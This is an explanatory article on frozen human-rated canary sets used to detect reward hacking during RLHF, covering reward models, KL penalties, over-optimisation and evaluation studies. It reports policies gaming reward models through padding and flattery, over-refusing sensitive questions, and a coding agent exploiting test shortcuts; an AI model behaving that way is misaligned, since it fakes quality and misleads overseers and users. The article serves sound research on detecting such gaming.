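# Frozen human-rated canary sets for detecting reward hacking during reinforcement learning

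## Learned rewards, reward hacking and the idea of a fixed check

A frozen human-rated canary set is a fixed collection of prompts, usually stored with answers and people's ratings of them, that the developers of a language model keep out of training and consult while training goes on. They use it to check whether the score that training pushes upwards still agrees with human judgement. Such disagreement is mostly a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots towards qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a formula. People cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so a second model learns to predict their opinion and scores the answers instead, and sometimes the scores go up without the answers getting better.

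### The training loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that later language model systems have mostly followed. They started with an ordinary language model, drew four answers to each prompt and asked hired labellers to pick the best. They asked for a choice because people in their early trials struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Later work more often shows people two answers at a time. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn.

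These choices are the training data for the reward model, which is usually a language model with an added final layer that puts out a single number per answer. To turn such numbers into predicted choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

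$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give each answer an even chance; a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 4.1 therefore means nothing without another answer's score to compare it with. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and it grows large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. The formula also converts scores into a predicted win rate,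 which can be checked against people's real choices.

During reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran this for about 2 million answers. Their reward models had learned from as few as 5,000 human choices for writing-style tasks and from 60,000 for summarisation, so they scored roughly 33 to 400 answers for each human choice. In some runs, the researchers also collected new human choices on the policy's latest answers and retrained the reward model during training.

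Left to itself, this process can carry the policy into kinds of text that the reward model never met in its own training. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities of that answer under the current policy and the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It starts at zero and, with natural logarithms, is measured in nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment. At that level, the policy's answers are on average (geometric mean) $e^8$, or about 3,000, times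 as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are still valid, and Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Its protection depends on $\beta$, which developers have sometimes set very low. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 points off the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Lambert's August 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, lists recent recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have no such penalty. Even a strict penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the starting model, and a policy 8 nats away may be much improved or full of padding.

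### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Padding is the standard example of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving what people wanted, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces padding to the raters. Complicated answers are hard to judge and length looks like thoroughness, so people tend to favour longer answers. The reward model learns this preference along with their others, and reinforcement learning amplifies it because restating a point is easier than finding a better one. Reward models can learn to favour flattery in the same way, since raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

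Suppose a reward model scores a sound two-paragraph answer at 1.0 and the same answer with three paragraphs of restatement added at 2.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that people will prefer the padded version 73% of the time. If people who see both actually choose it only 40% of the time, training towards padding raises the reward while making the answers worse.

Over-optimisation develops over a training run, when training against an imperfect reward continues past the point where true quality stops rising and starts to fall. Early in a run, reward and quality tend to rise together. Later, the policy reaches kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, and reward can stop tracking quality. Bai and colleagues saw this while training for harmlessness. Many of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive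 question, and recommended therapy or professional help to users who had expressed any displeasure. Their explanation was that a stock refusal scores very well on hostile prompts and is easy to learn.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy, as Lambert explains, has got better at producing answers that the reward model scores highly, and may do so on new prompts too. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A check that reuses the same measure will miss the problem, because the fault is in the measure itself.

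### Why a rising reward settles nothing

During a run, developers watch the average reward. It rises if the answers improve or if the policy has found a weakness in the reward model, and developers can't tell which from the curve alone. *Reward Model Drift in LLMs*, a guide from Future AGI, which sells monitoring tools, makes the same point about any rising mean score.

New prompts help less than one might expect. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers recorded the reward every five steps on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a public benchmark outside the run's training prompts, and they call this an "external diagnostic". The prompts are external, but a reward model still supplies the scores. Such a curve can expose a policy that has merely fitted its training prompts. If the scorer overrates long answers, though, it will overrate them on Arena-Hard as well. (The *Rufus-Air*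 developers subtracted a penalty for length and plotted the mean length of answers, which deals with that one weakness and leaves open any that they had not thought of.)

The reward model may also become less reliable as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on crowdworkers' choices that it had not trained on. It agreed with 74% of choices between answers from their earliest models, 70% where an older reward model had already picked out the better answers, and 67% where the answers came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Part of that decline may be only because good answers are closer in quality and so harder for anyone to rank. Even so, the scores are least informative at the stage of training where developers rely on them most.

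The direct remedy is to ask people again. Bai and colleagues describe the rigorous version, which is to save the policy at various points in the run, have crowdworkers compare the saved copies, and check the results against the reward model's scores. They note that this is slow and expensive, but it is worth doing because experiments with human raters have found ratings falling while the reward kept rising.

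Ziegler and colleagues included a form of this check in their training loop from the start. At a steady rate, labellers saw two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy, and their choices gave a running estimate of how often the policy won. The researchers then added those comparisons to the reward model's training data. This was sensible because labels were scarce, and each new batch still gave a fair estimate for the current policy. But a comparison is no longer an independent test of a reward model that has trained on it.

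### The canary set and its other names

With a canary set, developers give up that saving. They choose the prompts before the run, store answers to them, collect human ratings of those answers, and keep all of it out of the training of both the policy and the reward model. At intervals, they have a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) answer the same prompts, then compare human judgments of the new answers with the reward model's predictions. Because the prompts and stored answers never change, easier prompts or weaker comparison answers cannot explain a different result at a later checkpoint.

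"Canary set" is not a settled term, and the various names researchers use for similar ideas do not always make clear who does the judging. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a "human audit" on 100 reserved science questions. The annotator saw answers from the trained policy and an untrained base model in random order, without the models' names. The annotator preferred the policy's answer 72 times and the base model's 6 times, with 13 ties and 9 cases marked unsure. These are human ratings on held-out prompts, but they compare only the finished policy with the base model and do not cover the training run in between.

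The "hidden anchor" in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) checks each answer against a stored correct solution that the researchers keep out of all prompts and training signals. They track the share of answers that an AI judge accepts minus the share that match the solution. If acceptance rises but correctness does not, the policy has only become better at convincing the judge. A canary set follows nearly the same logic, but uses human raters instead of exact matching.

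Other sources use the word "gold", which can mislead readers. In the simulations that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a large "gold" reward model takes the place of people, and a smaller model trained to imitate it supplies the reward. The gold scores therefore come from a model, and such an experiment does not test how well they match human judgments. Future AGI recommends a "frozen preference set" of human-labelled answer pairs for retesting the reward model at intervals. Ziegler and colleagues' paper uses the phrase "validation samples".

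The word "canary" comes from the caged birds miners took underground to warn of gas, and it already has other uses in computing. In a canary release, engineers give a new version of a service to a small share of its users before everyone gets it. Google's *Canarying Releases* also defines the trial as limited in time and including an evaluation of the change. Unlike a canary set, a canary release needs live traffic from users.

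A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put into its files. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, whose makers wanted developers to be able to filter the files out of training data. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes using the string to check whether a model has seen the test, since a model that can reproduce the string probably has. The developers of a canary set could sensibly put a canary string in it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses "canaries" differently, to mean triggers planted in private documents to reveal whether those documents were used in reinforcement learning.

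### Where a program checks the answer

A human-rated set is most useful where the reward stands in for human judgement. Much current reinforcement learning does not use a reward model of that kind. In mathematics and programming, a program can instead compare the final answer with a known solution or run tests on the code. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation, but Wang and colleagues note that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same credit to a lucky guess with invented reasoning as to a valid derivation.

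For code, the obvious held-out check is a further set of tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, keeps some tests hidden because a hacked solution should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. This check errs in both directions. Some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and in three cases the coding agent Claude Code exploited a shortcut that passed both visible and hidden tests. *EvilGenie* used human review to measure how often its detection methods raised false alarms, so people are still needed, but only to audit the tests occasionally. Open-ended answers have no such tests, so the check depends entirely on human ratings.

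## What a fixed set can and cannot show

A frozen canary set can show how often the reward model agrees with the stored human ratings. If the reward model doesn't change during training, this only needs to be measured once, because repeating the measurement every few hundred steps will give the same result regardless of what the policy has learned.

### Why agreement on stored answers stays constant

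Suppose the set holds $n$ prompts, each with two stored answers. Call the answer that people preferred $y_i^+$ and the other $y_i^-$. The reward model agrees with people on a pair if it gives $y_i^+$ the higher score, so its agreement over the whole set is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\,\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The prompts, answers and preferences are files that nobody edits, and $r$ is a network whose weights nobody updates. The policy $\pi$ does not appear in the formula at all. Since training changes only $\pi$, $A$ is the same at step 0 and at step 2,000.

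A subtler statistic would not help. The reward model's average loss on the stored pairs and the match between its predicted win rates and people's real choices are just as constant, because both depend on the same fixed scores and ratings. Repeating the measurement also doesn't make it more precise, whereas drawing new pairs for each check would.

In a hypothetical training run, each of 500 canary prompts is stored with a reference answer and an answer from the starting model. Human raters preferred the starting model's answer on 310 prompts (62%), and the reward model agreed with the raters on 350 (70%). By step 2,000, raters prefer the policy's new answers to the same references only 48% of the time. When the developers rerun the reward model on the stored pairs, it again agrees with the original ratings on 350.

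The two results are compatible because the reward model's errors are not spread evenly. Suppose 100 of the starting model's 500 stored answers contain padding (all numbers invented):

| Starting model's stored answers | People prefer it to the reference | Reward model scores it above the reference | Reward model agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 direct answers | 264 (66%) | 230 (57.5%) | 300 (75%) |
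| 100 padded answers | 46 (46%) | 90 (90%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 500 | 310 (62%) | 320 (64%) | 350 (70%) |
| Same rates, but with 90% of answers padded | 48% | 87% | 52.5% |

The reward model overrates padding equally at step 0 and step 2,000. This matters little at first because only one answer in five is padded. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that score well, and by step 2,000 it pads nine in ten. The reward-human gap, which is the win rate the reward model predicts minus the win rate in human ratings, grows from 2 points to 39. The reward model now does little better than chance on the comparisons that training depends on. None of this shows up in the stored pairs, because the share of padded answers there stays at one in five.

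*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" between two quantities. The first is how well the reward model predicts preferences between answers from the policy that supplied its training comparisons. The second is how well it predicts preferences between answers from the policy after optimisation. Rerunning stored pairs from the starting model measures something close to the first, but over-optimisation affects the second.

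### The claim that accuracy on a frozen set will fall

Future AGI's guide to reward model drift defines drift as scores no longer tracking quality because the answers have moved away from the reward model's training data, while the model's weights stay the same. Yet it recommends repeatedly measuring the model's accuracy on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and treats a fall as the main sign of drift. These two claims can't both be right, because a model with unchanged weights gives the same text the same scores, so its accuracy on the set can't fall.

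The guide's own defence of the test shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Because the set is stable, it argues, any drop must be a real loss of skill rather than a change in the inputs. That is true, but drift as the guide defines it is a change in the inputs with no loss of skill on the old ones. A drop would be evidence of something else, such as a retrained reward model or a set that people had rated afresh by new standards. (The guide does list changing human standards as a cause of drift, and a new round of ratings could reveal that.)

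Future AGI's guide uses the fixed set to confirm problems flagged by an earlier check. Developers first compare the distribution of current reward scores with the distribution from a period when the reward model was known to be good. That comparison does respond to changes in the policy, but it also responds to real improvement, so the guide tells developers to confirm any problem by measuring accuracy on the fixed set before they act. In the invented run, the scores would shift noticeably as padding spread. Each time the developers reran the 500 pairs, they would find 350 agreements as before and conclude that the shift was harmless.

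The guide also suggests two measurements that avoid this problem because they depend on what the policy currently writes: having a judge from outside the training loop score the same live answers as the reward model, and watching whether several reward models start to disagree about those answers.

Zhao also lists accuracy on held-out preferences among the things to monitor during training, and for one family of methods that is sound advice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply an implied reward,

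$$r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. This reward changes with every update to the policy, and accuracy on held-out pairs changes with it. Even then, the figure concerns how the policy ranks two answers somebody else supplied. A policy could rank them correctly and still write a worse answer than either.

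### Four ways to use the set during a run

A check can respond to a training run only if the scorer, the answers, or the weight given to each stored answer changes during the run.

| Arrangement | What changes between checks | What it can detect | What it misses | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stored answers, re-scored by a reward model or judge that may have changed | The scorer | Damage from retraining the reward model; an unannounced update to a judge | Everything the policy does | None after the first round |
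| B. Fresh answers, rated by people | The policy's answers | A falling human win rate; a widening reward-human gap | Faults that the raters also fall for; faults on kinds of prompt outside the set | A new round at every check |
| C. Fresh answers, rated by a second scorer | The policy's answers | Exploits that work on the training reward but not on the second scorer | Errors that both scorers share | None at each check, but some to test the second scorer |
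| D. Stored answers, weighted by the current policy's probabilities | The weights | A shift towards kinds of answer already in the set | Kinds of answer that nobody stored | None after the first round |

Re-scoring stored answers (A) makes sense when the reward model changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs during some runs, and a developer who rents a commercial model as a judge may get a new version without notice. If agreement in the invented run fell from 350 pairs to 320 after retraining, the reward model would have become worse at judging answers like the starting model's. But it might have become better at judging the current policy's answers, so the drop alone would not justify discarding the new version. Re-scoring can also rule out a changed judge as the cause when another check raises an alarm.

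If the reward model is supposed to be frozen, its count should stay the same, so checking the count is a useful test of the software. A count other than 350 suggests that somebody has loaded the wrong weights, changed the reward model's prompt format, or started cutting off long answers. Rounding differences between machines might flip one or two near-ties, but not 30 pairs.

Human ratings of fresh answers (B) are the only direct measure of whether people still like what the policy writes. They are expensive because none of the earlier ratings can be reused for the new answers. With 500 prompts, three raters per comparison and 20 checkpoints, a run would need 30,000 ratings, which is half as many as Ziegler and colleagues collected to train a summarisation reward model in the first place. Cutting this to 200 prompts, one rater and five checkpoints brings it down to 1,000, with much more noise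 in each result. (If people rate several fresh answers to each prompt, developers can also calculate an advantage correlation, which tests whether reward model and raters agree on which answers are better than that prompt's average.)

More ratings won't help a canary set detect a flaw that the raters themselves like. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when people judge a reward model by the policy it produces, evaluation and training both rely on human approval, so their failures tend to coincide. The check works in the invented run because raters disliked the padded answers. If they had liked them, as raters often do, the reward model would have predicted their preferences correctly, and the gap would have stayed small while the answers got longer without becoming more useful.

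A second scorer (C) can score fresh answers at every checkpoint, which only requires running a model. How much it adds depends on how much its errors differ from those of the training reward. If it also scored 90% of padded answers above their references, it would rate the worsening policy as highly as the training reward did. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons could easily share such a fault.

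Weighting the stored answers (D) is the least familiar arrangement. It uses the fact that a language model can calculate the probability of any text, including text that it did not write. If the starting model $\rho$ wrote stored answer $y_i$, that answer receives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\rho(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

and the estimated human win rate of the current policy is $\sum_i w_i h_i / \sum_i w_i$, where $h_i$ is 1 if people preferred $y_i$ to the reference and 0 if they did not. An answer that has become more likely during training counts for more. Suppose each padded answer in the invented set has become 4.5 times as likely as it was and each direct answer one-eighth as likely. The estimate is then

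$$\frac{264\times 0.125 + 46\times 4.5}{400\times 0.125 + 100\times 4.5} = \frac{240}{500} = 48\%$$

which recovers the decline without a single new rating. The example is kind to the method, though, because the set happened to contain 100 rated examples of the very thing the policy learned to do. If the policy had learned a trick that appears in none of the stored answers, there would have been no rating to give more weight to. Real weights are also far less tidy than these, and as the policy moves away from the starting model a handful of answers come to dominate the estimate.

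### Does agreement before training predict the outcome?

Agreement on stored answers is still worth measuring once, because developers often have several reward models to choose from, and accuracy on a fixed set of rated pairs is the standard way to compare them. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 test how well that accuracy predicts the results of training. Together, they suggest that it is useful for ruling out bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among decent ones.

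*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the four studies in which people judged the trained policies. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The choices came from 6,120 people and covered 20 models. A second part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 sampled responses. These prompts come mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

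To find out which benchmark scores matter, the researchers used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as the chosen answer, with one from a randomly drawn rank, as the rejected answer. They then trained a copy on those pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the trained copies and three unmodified Llama models.

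The choice of reward model made a difference. The best copy finished 44 points above the worst on Chatbot Arena's rating scale, which means it would win about 56% of their direct comparisons if the scale works like chess ratings. Four of the nine copies finished slightly below the model they had started from, but those differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on individual human choices predicted these results best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Accuracy in telling correct answers from incorrect ones predicted them less well. How well a reward model ranked the 20 Chatbot Arena models had almost no correlation with the outcome, and scores on RewardBench, the main earlier benchmark for reward models, had a negative one. However, the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly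 for doing well on RewardBench, and a correlation within such a narrow range of scores may not hold across the whole range.

A correlation of 0.77 from nine cases is also imprecise. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, before any allowance for the many metrics the researchers tried. Frick, Li and colleagues' online summary of the study, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, lists each reward model's accuracy on the harder prompts. Those accuracies correlate with the final ratings at 0.71 (a calculation from the published tables). Without the two Athene reward models, which several of the same researchers had developed, the correlation is 0.28. InternLM2's 7-billion and 20-billion-parameter reward models had similar accuracies, 62.1% and 61.0%, yet the policies trained with them finished 31 rating points apart.

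One baseline in the same list, NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently just favours the longer answer. It agreed with people on 59.8% of the harder prompts, ahead of three of the nine reward models used in the experiment. On the checkable prompts it did worse than chance, choosing the correct answer 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time in programming. A policy trained on this baseline would learn to ramble, a form of reward hacking that the baseline's accuracy on human ratings would not reveal.

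The study probably understates how much can go wrong in reinforcement learning. The reward models scored only answers that the base model produced before training began, so the policy could not find the reward models' weak points by trial and error. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new answers during training, may place different demands on a reward model.

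Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this difference with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers (here 16) from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The models' accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the resulting scores on tasks such as mathematics and programming tests, which involved no human raters.

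Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models, and the relationship between benchmark score and policy quality largely disappeared. Very weak reward models did produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some top-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy had, or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks and conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

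Even the plateau may look better than it should, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint they found for each reward model across a range of settings. A run that peaked early and then collapsed would get the same score as one that reached the same height and stayed there. This is a fair way to compare the best policy each reward model can produce, but it removes from the results the over-optimisation that a canary set is meant to detect.

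Part of the reason accuracy falls short is that it takes no account of how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this matters. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores three likely answers at 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, in exactly the order people would. Its accuracy is perfect, but the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The researchers measure the spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores given to answers sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

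$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

with other quantities, such as answer length, held fixed. Shrinking the spread of scores to a tenth cuts the variance a hundredfold and makes this minimum time about 4.6 times as long. The spread also depends on which answers the policy tends to give, so a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may barely separate another's. That would fit the trouble with mismatched parent models in *RewardBench 2*, although Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

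In the experiments, ArmoRM, a published reward model, supplied the true reward in place of human raters. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection written by other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of −0.51 with the gain, partly because the sixth model was designed to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best with the gain, at 0.94.

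For anyone building a canary set, the five ordinary reward models are more informative than the artificial one. The ordinary model trained only on the starting policy's answers agreed with ArmoRM on 66.0% of pairs from that policy and 63.0% of pairs from UltraFeedback. The one trained only on UltraFeedback agreed on 58.7% and 76.2%, respectively. A fixed set made of other models' answers would put the second model 13 points ahead, even though it is less accurate on the answers it would score during training. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models with this profile were ineffective for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

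High variance does not protect against reward hacking either. In tests of four publicly available reward models on several starting policies, the model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the largest rise in training reward for every policy, without a matching rise in true reward. A developer watching only the training reward would have picked it as the best of the four.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, reach a different conclusion about whose answers the test should contain. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the human preferences in each copy. Each model in turn played the part of the true judge while the other nine served as imperfect rewards, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they calculated how much of the available improvement the imperfect reward delivered:

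$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score from the true judge, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the imperfect reward, and $\pi^*$ is one trained directly on the true judge's scores. If training on the true judge gains 2 points and training on the imperfect reward gains 1.2, the result is 0.6.

Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in the measure among policies trained by PPO. Building the test from the policy's own starting model, instead of the mixture of models in RewardBench, did not reliably improve the prediction. The rank correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, and it fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling.

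The disagreement with Razin and colleagues probably comes from how each group made its imperfect reward models. Reversing preferences at random spreads errors across every kind of answer, so almost any test will detect them. Razin and colleagues varied which answers the reward models learned from, which makes each model more accurate on some kinds of answer than on others. Real reward models seem closer to the second case, since their known faults involve specific features such as length and flattery. If so, the stored answers should be chosen to resemble what the policy will write, as far as that can be predicted.

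Some details of the test seem to improve its predictions. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same annotation budget, collecting more than the usual two answers per prompt gave a stronger correlation. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, perhaps because a policy under strong optimisation soon stops producing answers that the judge scores as bad. Frick and colleagues got better predictions by using a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy, which raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine reward models, that improvement is far too small to prove it, but the reasoning holds for the invented run, where an average of 70% hid a category at 50%.

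Wen and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy before a run predicts over-optimisation during it. They derived that if the model's errors were normally distributed random noise, better accuracy should mean less over-optimisation. In their experiments, however, reward models of similar accuracy led to different outcomes. As the training reward climbed, the true score held up in some runs and fell in others, and the accuracy measured beforehand did not predict which would happen.

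## Building the set: prompts, stored answers and raters

Every checkpoint has to answer the canary prompts, so they are the first thing to get right.

### Random and targeted prompts

Most of the set should be a random sample of the prompts meant for training, which developers remove before the run begins. Random sampling lets them estimate the policy's win rate over all the training prompts. If people prefer the policy's answer on 48% of 400 sampled prompts, its overall win rate is probably within about five points of that. A hand-picked set doesn't support this kind of estimate.

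When some important kinds of prompt are scarce, developers can draw a fixed number of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is in training. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) sampled by kind to adapt HealthBench for Japan. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. For each of 15 medical specialties, the researchers drew 10 specialised and 10 general cases, with a mix of cases that seemed to need little rewriting and cases that seemed to need a lot.

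A random sample will contain few examples of any rare problem, so a second, smaller part of the set targets weaknesses that developers already suspect. Besides length and flattery, Lambert lists formatting habits and prefix bias, where the opening of an answer has too much influence on which one people prefer. Each targeted prompt needs a control, meaning a similar prompt on which the suspicious behaviour would be right. Without controls, a policy that had merely become curt, quarrelsome or reckless would look cured. These examples are invented:

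| Suspected weakness | Prompt that invites it | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | Compare three ways of financing a small bakery |
| Flattery | Is this business plan ready to send? (It contains a serious arithmetic mistake) | The same question with the mistake corrected |
| Confident error | Summarise a novel that does not exist | Summarise a novel that does |
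| Needless refusal | How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop? | How do I break into my neighbour's laptop? |

Developers should report results for random and targeted prompts separately, because the pooled win rate depends on how many targeted prompts they wrote. Suppose the policy wins 56% of comparisons with the reference answers on 400 random prompts and 30% on 100 targeted ones (invented numbers). The pooled win rate is 50.8%. With 200 targeted prompts it would be 47.3%, and the same policy would seem worse than the reference answers.

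### Stored answers from several policies

If the stored answers all come from the starting model, the set tests the reward model only on the kind of answers produced at the beginning of the run. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows how misleading that can be. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and also tested ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. On summaries from a policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance. A set without those summaries would have made ROUGE look weak but usable. The team's reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from the trained policy.

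Developers need answers from strongly optimised policies before they have run the training that produces them. They can take some from earlier runs, or from a short pilot run with a weak KL penalty. Best-of-N sampling is cheaper because it needs no training at all. Its distance from the starting model follows from a formula,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.2 nats for the best of 8 answers and 5.2 nats for the best of 512. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels on answers from both kinds of policy, and the ones they trained by reinforcement learning lay between 1.8 and 19 nats from their starting points. Sampling alone therefore won't reach the answers found late in a long run. (They admit to having had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, and chose "what seemed best at the time".)

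Each prompt needs one good stored answer as a reference to compare fresh answers against. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers gave reference summaries of news articles an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave the articles' first three sentences 6.23. Length explained part of this, since the opening sentences had about 50% more characters. Of 20 cases they examined where a labeller had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more, the reference left out a key point in 13 and contained information that was not in the article in 10. The references came from "highlights" on news sites, whose readers had already seen the headline. Beating references like these is weak evidence of quality, so raters should check the reference answers before the set is frozen.

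### Known hacks and probe pairs

Developers should also store answers containing tricks that earlier policies learned, such as padding or a stock refusal, together with human ratings of them. Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on some artificial examples. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and are not asking for advice. The smaller model preferred the original summary only 34% of the time, while the larger preferred it 75% of the time. In another test, they compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The larger model preferred the single title 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller, so a bigger reward model evidently does not remove every weakness.

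In these tests the researchers decided for themselves which summary was better, and few people would disagree with them. A subtler trick needs human ratings, because people may turn out to like it.

A probe pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single controlled way. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so when a reward model gets one wrong it is hard to tell why. Stiennon and colleagues made their probe pairs by asking labellers to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. Other labellers, who did not know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The smaller reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the larger one 82.8%, close to the human rate. But when the edit had shortened the summary, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

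This gap was hard to see in the average because most of the edits made summaries longer. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures. On edits that shortened the summary, the larger model scored 66.0% and people scored 76.2%. On edits that lengthened it, the model scored 89.2% and people 88.6%. Calculations from the published table imply that only about 24% of the edits shortened the text, and that an equal mix would have put the model about 5 points behind people overall instead of 2. So the pairs should include as many good cuts as good additions.

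Probe pairs, like other stored answers, should be used to test the reward model before the run. They can reveal a weakness in the reward model, but checking whether the policy exploits it requires fresh answers from the policy to the targeted prompts.

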